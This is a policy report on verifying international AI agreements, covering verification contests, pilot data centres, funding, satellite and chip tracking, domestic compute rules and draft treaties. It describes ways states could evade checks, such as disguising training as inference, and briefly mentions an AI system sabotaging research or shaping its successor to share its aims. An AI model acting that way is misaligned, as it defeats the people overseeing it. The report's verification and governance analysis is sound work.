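4. The teams enter into a series of mock agreements. They can install verification devices on their own clusters and, if both sides agree, on each other's.
5. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught, and to teams that prove another team has broken one.

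The mock agreements would also help address a common objection to early research, that engineers may spend years building tools for a rule no treaty ever contains. Amodo Design concedes that some tools work for only one rule, though others can check several, and asks companies and governments to say which rules matter most. If the organisers changed the agreement from one round to the next, they could see which tools remained useful.

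The Institute's examples vary widely in difficulty. One agreement might allow inference but forbid the main phase of training. Another might forbid a team from running a particular model or a close variant of it, or from answering questions about making viruses more dangerous. The hardest would allow reinforcement learning, which trains a model by favouring its better answers, only if the purpose was to make the model safer. The Institute suspects that this rule may be impossible to verify even in principle. If the contest confirmed that, diplomats would know not to build a treaty around it.

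Lucid Computing answers the objection similarly in its pilot. It treats the claim to be verified as an input and plans to choose a combination of equipment to suit it. It also intends to publish standard formats for job records and its red team's methods, which other projects could use whatever rule a treaty eventually contained.

No contest can fully imitate a hostile state. The competition includes a paper review by judges partly because teams playing by the rules will not blackmail an employee or plant a back door in a chip factory. The Institute accepts that even with this review, the competition would fall well short of what a leading intelligence service could do. It sees the contest as better than developing tools with no opponent, which is roughly how most of them have been developed so far.

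### A pilot data centre and government research

Even if every component passed its own tests, the whole system might be too slow or too expensive. The Institute therefore wants the consortium to coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. The aim is to agree on one complete design and show that it can run frontier AI at a reasonable cost, probably after several smaller pilots.

The Institute gives no price for this facility, but it cites RAND's estimates for a data centre designed to protect model weights from theft. A proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million. This facility would need a different design from RAND's data centre, because some verification devices would give spies and disloyal staff extra ways to attack. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore affects the design of the building as well as the negotiations.

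American intelligence agencies would help look for ways to fool the pilot's equipment. They have the right skills, but an agency that discovers how to fool a tap might prefer to keep the method secret for use against a rival. Lucid Computing and its host institute avoid part of this problem by agreeing on publication rules before testing begins. A government pilot could do the same, though it would be much harder to make an intelligence agency comply.

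The last of the five recommendations is that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) run their own programmes. DARPA would build complete prototypes, while the NSF would fund the underlying science, including work that needs equipment too expensive for a single university laboratory. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for new research organisations under its X-Labs initiative, so Congress would not have to approve more money. These programmes would overlap with the consortium, but the Institute thinks the work is urgent enough to justify several parallel attempts. It cites Vela as a precedent for DARPA's part, though Vela began when test-ban talks were already under way.

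None of this would be expensive by government standards. Suppose a programme had a budget of $200 million and spent $50 million on a prototyping cluster, $50 million on a proof-of-concept data centre and $10 million on prizes. The remaining $90 million would pay for fifty engineers, at $500,000 a year each, for about three and a half years. These are rough assumptions, but three and a half years is longer than most of the published lead times.

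### Who pays now

Current spending is far below that. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton estimated in August 2026 that the field had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million, on technical verification for international agreements. He counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects worldwide. The Institute's figure of barely 50 people is higher, probably because it includes people who are not full-time engineers. He runs Amodo Design, would benefit from more funding, and says he is "talking our own book", but someone in his position should know most of the other projects.

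In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises joint funding rounds for several donors, ran a philanthropic round for security hardware attached to AI chips. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million, for a total of $4.1 million (roughly £3 million). The round recommended $1.229 million, or about 30% of the total, for Amodo Design. If the donors paid the full amount, the round could account for a fifth or more of everything spent on the field by August 2026. Because the field depends so heavily on a few donors, it could shrink quickly if one of them stopped giving.

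The British government spends much more on general AI safety. On 24 October 2026 it announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful models before release. That is more than eight times the highest estimate of what the world had spent on verification. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also lists £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory and investment in tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but does not mention treaty verification.

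AISI could add verification to its work fairly cheaply. tomsmilton suggests that it start by reviewing existing pilots and trying to disguise training as inference, which it could do without funding outside groups. Later it could award grants, build its own team and invite other governments to joint experiments. He thinks £10 million would be enough to put Britain in the lead, which may well be true, mainly because so few others are working on verification.

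AISI has already pooled money from governments and companies for its Alignment Project. New Kerala's *OpenAI, Microsoft join UK-led global coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reported in February that the project's funding had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic backer, lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute among the other partners. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, not on checking what another country does with its chips. But it shows that rival companies will contribute to a fund run by a public body, as the proposed consortium would need them to do.

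Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds work that is closer to verification. Its Scaling Trust programme, worth £50 million according to Granted AI, aims to let AI agents belonging to different people negotiate securely and check each other's claims. ARIA published its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) on 10 February. *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice for applicants, lists funding of £200,000 to £2 million for software tools and £2–3 million for each research centre. In the programme's Arena, teams will compete in open contests for a multi-million-pound prize pool.

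The Arena has a similar format to the Institute's contest, and some of the security research could be useful for both. But the Arena's contestants are AI agents that need to cooperate, so a tool could do well there without being tested against anyone trying to hide a training run.

Britain is also paying for shared test equipment. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes a laboratory where start-ups and researchers can test new AI hardware in full racks, funded with £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from a government department. Its cost is in the same range as the Institute's estimate for a prototyping cluster, though it is not for verification. The reasoning is also much the same, since small teams cannot test hardware on other companies' closed systems.

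The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* has raised more than $10 million since October 2023 from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It funds AI safety research generally, so verification projects would have to compete with other safety research for grants.

The largest gifts from companies are computing time. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British universities computing time worth $50 million a year for five years, for research on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The same month, eleven companies pledged AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that uses AI for science. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* puts Nvidia's share at $1 billion,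 AMD's at $500 million and OpenAI's at $200 million.

Donations on this scale suggest that the companies could easily equip a verification laboratory if they chose to. They would need to donate machines rather than computing time, because verification engineers who rent a server over the internet can run software on it but can't splice its network cables or open its case.

In the United States, the Institute was still asking DARPA and the NSF in August to set up programmes for verification research. It also asked Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, though mostly for other work. Until the US government funds its own programme, it will have little influence over the design of the tools it would have to rely on in a treaty with China.

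### Commercial customers

Businesses might eventually pay for some of the same tools. A company that rents a large AI model cannot easily tell whether the supplier has substituted a cheaper one. Kimi's Vendor Verifier, an existing tool that Cankaya mentions, addresses part of this problem. It works only for models with published weights, because the customer needs a copy of the model to produce answers to compare with the supplier's. For a private model, the customer would have to rely on a third party or on evidence from the hardware.

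Cankaya also sees a use in protecting critical infrastructure that depends on AI chips in another country. An electricity grid operator, for example, would want to know that nobody abroad had tampered with the model it was using. This is closer to the treaty problem, since the operator may have to worry about a foreign government. AI companies could be a third group of customers. The Institute suggests they could prove to one another that none of them trains on particularly dangerous biological data, a precaution each might hesitate to take alone.

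Nobody knows how large this market will be. tomsmilton thinks every AI data centre may eventually contain verification equipment, but gives no sales figures. The Institute is more cautious and says much of the necessary work has no clear commercial potential. The two views are partly compatible, because a business might buy a finished device without paying for the research behind it.

Tools built for these customers would probably not withstand a hostile state. A supplier that secretly substitutes a cheaper model has to do it often to save much money. If it does so for 10% of requests, 50 random checks have a 99.5% chance of catching it. A state might need to hide only 0.1% of its workloads, and 50 random checks would have about a 5% chance of catching that. Most commercial customers also trust the chip's manufacturer, but a rival government has no reason to.

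The choice of parts will reflect this difference. Participants at the Berkeley workshop compared two ways to build a network tap. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, while chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture offer better security. A firm selling to ordinary businesses would have good reason to choose the cards. If its product became the standard, treaty engineers might have to replace equipment that data centre owners had only just bought.

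Commercial sales would still help with the later stages by giving factories experience in making the devices and technicians experience in installing them. They would also show how often the devices fail when nobody has tampered with them. Businesses could therefore pay for much of the manufacturing experience, but a government or philanthropist would still have to pay for testing whether the devices can withstand a foreign intelligence service.

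### Research as a reason to wait

A government that does not want an agreement can pay for research and tell everyone to wait for the results. The nuclear test-ban talks are a warning, because the United States was still citing inadequate verification in 1972, after more than a decade of seismic research. Research can also reveal new ways to cheat, as it did in 1959, and a government can use each one to argue for more delay.

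The Institute's proposals can be used this way because they are meant to appeal to people who disagree about slowing AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. They say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages. This broad appeal makes the research easier to fund, since a senator who opposes any treaty can vote for it, but such a vote doesn't show whether the senator would support a treaty later.

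Waiting for better tools can also be the right decision. In the signing formula, with B = 10, L = 100, q = 0.3 and s = 2, an agreement is worth 2 to a state if its tools catch 80% of cheating and 6.5 if they catch 95%. If the better tools are two years away, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of losing the political opportunity to sign in the meantime is below about 69%. This ignores what the state loses by going two years without an agreement. If the opportunity is likely to last only 6 to 12 months, the state should sign with the tools it has.

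A funder can make delay harder to excuse by setting the standard for verification tools in advance. The consortium would first decide what it wants to verify and when the tools must be ready. It could also state how often a tool must catch cheating on a particular rule, and have an outside red team test the tool and publish the results. If the tool passed and a government still refused to negotiate, other governments and that government's voters could see that the engineering was not the obstacle.

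## Steps one country or company can take alone

Without foreign consent, a government can watch a rival's data centres from space, track the chips its own companies export and regulate its own AI developers. A company can let in outside evaluators whenever it chooses. People often propose these steps for other reasons, such as catching smugglers, but each also builds part of the capacity a treaty would need. Much of that capacity would have to change before a rival could rely on it.

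### Watching a rival's data centres

The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it. Under Recommendation 12 of its plan, the agencies would use intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared imagery, and records of the chip supply chain. One reason is that countries may have data centres they haven't listed. The other is that the United States may want a deal before taps and recomputation are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

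Satellite pictures can already provide some of the verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two data centres with what their owners and local authorities said about them.

The first is a 100-megawatt site that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the first phase. The pictures fit the later date much better.

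The second site is Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has about 200,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines there, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After local complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The April photographs were taken from a hired aeroplane, which nobody could fly over a Chinese site, but analysts can also count turbines in satellite pictures. From the size of a new substation, analysts also estimated that it would supply about 150 megawatts, close to the local utility's figure.

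Neither case shows what the chips were doing. A finished data centre changes little on the outside, so pictures are better for tracking construction than operation. Heat-sensing cameras might help. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, and the Federation suggests studying whether such images would be useful.

To estimate the number of chips at a site from a picture, analysts start with the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organisation counts the fans and cooling units outside a building, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out how much power the computers inside could use. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It assumes that the computers use about 1.74 watts in total for every watt their chips draw. If the power estimate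 is 300 megawatts and each chip draws one kilowatt, the site could hold about 172,000 chips. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the number anywhere from 123,000 to 241,000. A state could therefore keep tens of thousands of undeclared chips inside a declared building, and the pictures would still be consistent with its declaration.

Finding unlisted sites is harder still. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. It learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and a state would try to keep a secret data centre out of all these sources. Epoch AI found one Amazon site by reading which Mississippi county it was in and then searching pictures of the area. The Federation doubts that analysts could always find even a very large data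 centre without such a clue.

Intelligence agencies would presumably do better than Epoch AI, which concentrates on American sites that opened in 2024 or later and cannot intercept messages. But pictures alone are unlikely to raise the share of chips found from 45% to the 98.5% that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could find.

Much of what this work produces would still be useful under a treaty, including trained analysts and a map of known sites to check a rival's declarations against. Some of the work has to be done early, because pictures of a building under construction may show where the rows of racks will go, but only until the roof is on.

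Intelligence from spies and intercepted messages is less useful for verifying a treaty. A government that finds a secret site this way may be unable to prove the site exists to its rival, or to a neutral inspector, without exposing its source. Such discoveries also don't reassure the rival about the government's own conduct.

### Tracking exported chips

Chip sales records can reveal computing power that satellites miss. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US Commerce Department use chipmakers' knowledge of their customers to build a registry of AI chips. A registry would show who bought a chip, but not whether a smuggler later sent it elsewhere. To detect this, the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some way of confirming that nobody has diverted them to countries such as China.

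The Act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. According to people familiar with the talks, his was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

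The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require one of several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits at the customer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects to these audits because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, and it would apply equally to inspections under a treaty.

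Ping-based location checking, the option that has attracted the most attention, times a chip's replies to signals from known servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A different machine could still answer in the chip's place, so the reply needs a cryptographic signature that only the right chip can produce.

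Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to tell whether a chip has moved from Malaysia to China. It would not be enough for the two states in the first section, because B wants to know whether A's chips are in a listed data centre or an unlisted one nearby.

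The dispute over the Act shows how a legal requirement can bring a tool into use. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chipmaker Nvidia, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia did not confirm. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. The announcement followed new allegations of smuggling and came days before Nvidia's chief executive faced senators.

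Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025, so the main change in November was the pressure to use it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that reads data from each server and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it also provides cryptographic evidence that the parts are genuine. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as the Colossus data center alone contains. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who ignore it.

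Even perfect location data would not show who is using a chip. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, the registry could have recorded the correct location of every chip without showing that Moonshot was using them.

### Why China might distrust the tracking tool

China has opposed these controls from the start. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence bill. In November, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the restriction "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The state-run Global Times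 quoted him in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

China has also complained about what the chips might contain. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip that the company was selling there. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, says the Act forbids backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. Foster also plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A Chinese official who worries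 that location tracking is a first step towards remote control could cite that plan as evidence.

A treaty could use the signed replies, the network of servers and the experience of telling real diversions from faulty readings. It could not adopt the system unchanged, because the data goes to an American company for American government audits, and the Act covers only chips that leave the United States. China would want servers it controlled and the same checks on American data centres. Its engineers would also want to examine the chip's security features, which Nvidia might refuse to show them.

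The controls could also reduce the number of chips that such a system covers. If Chinese companies buy fewer American chips to avoid being tracked, more of China's computing power will come from Chinese manufacturers, whose records the US government cannot demand. The Institute for Progress hopes that restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment as well would prevent this. Those restrictions would keep the chip supply easier to count, but they would also give the Chinese government another grievance.

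### Regulating one's own companies

Domestic rules avoid part of this problem, since a government that restricts its own developers is not using the tool against a rival. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out four ways for the US government to control how fast American companies develop frontier AI. They would start with the simplest and move towards the more demanding ones, using either the second or the third but not both.

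| Option | Example figures | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | 100% of compute serves outside customers | That nobody is training new models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its compute, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least 9 months earlier | Whether a model is helping with AI research |
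| A limit on risk | No more than a 1% existential risk per month | How dangerous the company's work is likely to be |

The pause is an incomplete stopgap. During it, a company could stockpile AI-generated data for later training and keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The second option leaves 5% of compute for making models more capable. Publication is supposed to spare auditors from deciding whether a project is really about safety, which is often unclear even to the people doing it. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the computing and have to give the results to its competitors. But if it has to publish everything, it may keep its best code out of the safety experiments, which would make them less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some secrets, and raise the share once the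 arrangement worked. They assume in their projections that safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations. This would close the gap in the example of states A and B, where a listed site could legally produce answers for use in training elsewhere. Auditors could enforce this rule only if they saw what data went into training as well as how the chips were used.

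Under the third option, developers would probably release a model to the public before they could use it in their own research. The delay would also postpone when an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Lifland and colleagues expect the rule to slow progress most when AI is greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object. Auditors would need to look at a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research, much as the AI inspectors would in Cankaya's design.

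The fourth option would limit the estimated danger itself, defined as the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes power from people. Several outside assessors would each work inside the companies with an employee's access and estimate the risk over a coming period. The government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Unlike the other options, this one could reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design. But it depends much more on judgement, and Lifland and colleagues admit that a government could abuse it to punish a company it disliked.

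Lifland and colleagues base their 1% figure on an example. They suppose that full-speed development from automated coding to AI better than top experts at nearly everything would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% risk of AI taking over. Regulation might reduce this risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk per month would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. But regulation is meant to lengthen the development period. If it lasted 30 months, the 1% limit would allow a combined risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit closer to 0.6%. Either limit is very high by the standards of other industries. As Lifland and colleagues point out, American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

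### Why start at home, and what carries over

Lifland and colleagues now lean towards domestic rules before an international agreement, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*. One reason is that the US government can impose rules on its own companies without first agreeing with Beijing on the rules or the auditors. China might adopt similar rules because it too wants AI to be safe. If it did not at first, American experience would still be useful if conditions changed later. They also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and methods and sometimes steal them.

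They think government-backed auditors would be enough domestically. If penalties are harsh, protected whistleblowers and interviews might be enough to verify the compute shares. The Institute for Progress likewise believes that domestic rules may not need new technology, because companies fear legal action.

A foreign government has no such fear, which limits how much of the system would carry over. Domestic experience could show how to classify a chip's work, how often companies break a rule by accident, and which records an auditor needs. But it wouldn't show whether the checks could work against a state that controls the building and can tamper with the equipment. Lifland and colleagues expect an international version to need network taps or similar hardware, and more access for auditors.

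More of a domestic programme could carry over to a treaty if it used taps from the beginning, even where auditors and the threat of fines would be enough to enforce domestic rules. American companies would then pay some of the cost of installing taps at scale, and engineers would learn how the taps behave on busy commercial machines. Lifland and colleagues recommend trying out the verification methods even before the government enforces any limit.

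### Outside evaluators and audit laws

Companies can begin without waiting for these rules. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment.

By August, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. Many companies had also begun giving METR information for its Frontier Risk Report. This is evidence that a developer can give outsiders access without giving up all its secrets. Both developments predate the September pledges, so they don't show that either company has kept them.

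Lifland and colleagues distinguish several levels of access that an evaluator might have to a company, from answers to a list of questions, to an employee's login, to working inside the company every day. An evaluator with a login can read what staff have written down, while one who works in the office can also notice changes such as half the research team no longer coming to meetings. Neither can be sure how the company is using all its chips, so Lifland and colleagues suggest direct checks such as network taps.

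One recommendation is for companies and the government to settle the details of audits now, including who will do them and exactly what access auditors need. AI systems could help, partly because an auditor's AI assistant can have its memory wiped afterward, whereas a human auditor might take what they learned to a job with a competitor.

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, which is an argument for audit laws like the one in Illinois. Laws in California and New York have already led several AI companies to issue documents explaining how they manage risk, according to the Institute for Progress. An auditor can compare such a document with what the company does. But a state can only require audits of companies under its jurisdiction, and a federal agency might need an act of Congress to compel them.

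Auditors also need some independence from the companies that let them in. Lifland and colleagues expect developers to press assessors to find that their AI is safe, and they doubt that any institution can easily resist this. One remedy they mention is for the government to certify independent auditors, as it approves the bodies that accredit colleges or classify ships. Certification would help auditors resist pressure from companies, but not from the government.

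The most valuable thing these arrangements produce for a treaty may be experienced evaluators. An evaluator who has spent a year inside a frontier developer knows what normal work looks like and where someone might hide a training run, and few people in technical verification have that knowledge. Beijing would not accept these evaluators' reports as they stand, because the evaluators were chosen by American companies or appointed under American law. They also mostly assess whether a model is dangerous, and would need to learn how to check whether a state has kept to a rule. They could start by training inspectors from a body that both governments had agreed on.

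### The cost of going first

The Institute for Progress warns that enforcing limits only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. The size of the disadvantage depends on the step. Satellite monitoring and a chip registry don't slow American developers down. A pilot in which companies devote 5% of their compute to published safety research would slow them somewhat, but they would probably keep their lead.

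A serious slowdown would reduce the American lead over China much more. Lifland and colleagues put that lead at four to eight months. They estimate that if the United States halted development completely, China would take longer than that to catch up, about a year, because it would have fewer new American models to copy. On that estimate, a three-month halt would use up roughly a quarter of the year. They reply to critics that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

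That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the government would notice in time and then act. The lost months would not come back either. Good intelligence on Chinese computing power would make the slowdown safer, which is a reason to invest in monitoring first. American companies also cannot yet reliably stop a foreign state from stealing their models, so full speed may produce a smaller lead than it appears to. A company that used the slowdown to protect its models better could end up further ahead.

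The Soviet Union took a reversible step of this kind when it suspended nuclear tests in 1985. The United States did not join in, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. The Soviet military lost about 18 months of tests, and the suspension produced no treaty. But during those months the American environmentalists set up their seismic stations near the test site. A step that the other side doesn't match can evidently still produce something useful, at least when the country taking it also lets outsiders in to check.

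Washington could also give itself more time before going first. The Institute thinks tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and measures to stop Chinese companies copying American models might, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. But Beijing calls the chip controls coercion, so they would make Chinese cooperation harder to get even as they allowed a longer American slowdown. Lifland and colleagues estimate that a domestic slowdown can gain only about a year at present, whereas an international agreement could gain several years or even decades.

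## Treaties that begin with inspections and improve their tools later

Network taps and trusted chips may not be ready when governments want to sign an international AI agreement. Some planners think governments should sign anyway. Inspectors would count chips, watch doors and seal machines from the first day, and engineers would replace these methods as they finished better ones. The treaty could start sooner this way, but its first years would be more intrusive and more expensive.

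### Access in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that many of the ideal verification tools do not work yet, but argues that a state can often make up for a missing tool by giving inspectors more access.

The simplest example is locating chips. A chip could reliably report its own location only if nobody could extract the secret key it uses to sign its replies. Inspectors could instead visit each data centre now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. This needs no new technology, but the host has to let foreigners into the building and show them exactly where its chips are.

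Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. Companies are learning to train one model across many sites, so a violator may not need a single conspicuous building.

Access could also help inspectors keep chips at a known site out of a large training run, by letting them limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart imagine 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's questions and answers, but not the updates that machines exchange when they train a model together.

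Suppose that a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, so that a full update takes up 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of one megabyte per second, which is plenty for text, each exchange would take more than two days, and a training run may need thousands of them. A cheat who compressed the updates to a hundredth of their size would still wait about 33 minutes for each one. (The numbers are invented.)

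Scher and Thiergart think this method needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to guard the cables. It would not close the gap in the example of states A and B, because answers that a model generates for use in training are ordinary text and would pass through the slow connection with everything else.

More access cannot replace every tool. Re-running declared work requires a computer that both sides trust, which more inspectors cannot provide. Even full access to a model would not show whether it is dangerous, because the science of testing models is still at an early stage. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. They want engineers to start early on several of them, including trusted data centres and chips that can run models but not train them.

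More access also exposes more secrets, as the signing example showed. The approach needs less engineering at the start but much more political will, which Scher and Thiergart assume governments will have.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, applies the principle in a full draft treaty. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every kind of thinking until developers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

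The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council to run the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Even if both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have to bring in nearly every other country, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers failed.

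The treaty would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit in training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Because researchers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing every year, the treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms.

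Next, police and intelligence agencies would look for the chips. They would use sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one state demands when it suspects a violation. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies but very few private individuals.

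We can estimate the effect of a limit of 16 by assuming that an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, about half its rated speed.

| Chips training together | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 (the largest unmonitored cluster) | About 4 years |
| 1,600 (a hundred such clusters, linked without loss of speed) | About 2 weeks |
| 1,000 (1% of a monitored site with 100,000 chips) | About 3 weeks |
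| 100,000 (the whole site) | Less than 6 hours |

Progress in training across many sites would weaken the treaty, because a hundred linked clusters are a threat even if one small cluster poses little threat alone. A single cluster of 16 chips could also pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks, with no inspector there to notice. At a monitored site, inspectors would have about three weeks to catch an operator who diverted 1% of the chips, but only an afternoon if the operator diverted all of them.

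On the first day, inspectors would rely on continuous physical access to count chips, trace cables, install cameras and question staff. Telling training from inference would be harder. Checking the ban on research would be harder still, because a team can develop a forbidden idea for some time before it needs many chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

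While the halt was in force, engineers would develop tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves. With this finer control, states could allow more kinds of work and send fewer inspectors.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, could leak secrets, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist, and propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

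### The order of steps in "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI development continue, but slowly and in public. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The Project recommends the deal but does not predict that governments will follow it.

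Astral Codex Ten describes the checks in this order:

1. The two countries gain control of almost all their AI chips.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites".
3. Each country sends auditors to the other's whitesites. More auditors, in the chip factories, check that new chips go to whitesites too.
4. Monitoring devices show both sides what the whitesites are doing, and the auditors check that nobody has tampered with the devices.

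MIRI's draft treaty also starts with finding the chips and gathering them at monitored sites, but Plan A depends much more on the last step. MIRI's treaty forbids all large training runs, while Plan A lets companies keep training within agreed limits, so someone has to check that they comply.

The devices would take one to two years to prepare, so if the work began only with the deal in 2029, they would be ready in 2030 or 2031. In the scenario, AI research would have become fully automated in 2030 without the deal, so the two countries would be relying on people alone at about the most dangerous time.

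Until a rack's device worked, auditors could keep the rack sealed, which would be safe but would leave expensive machines idle. Or they could let it run and rely on the operator's records, interviews and spot checks, which would keep customers happy but make cheating easier.

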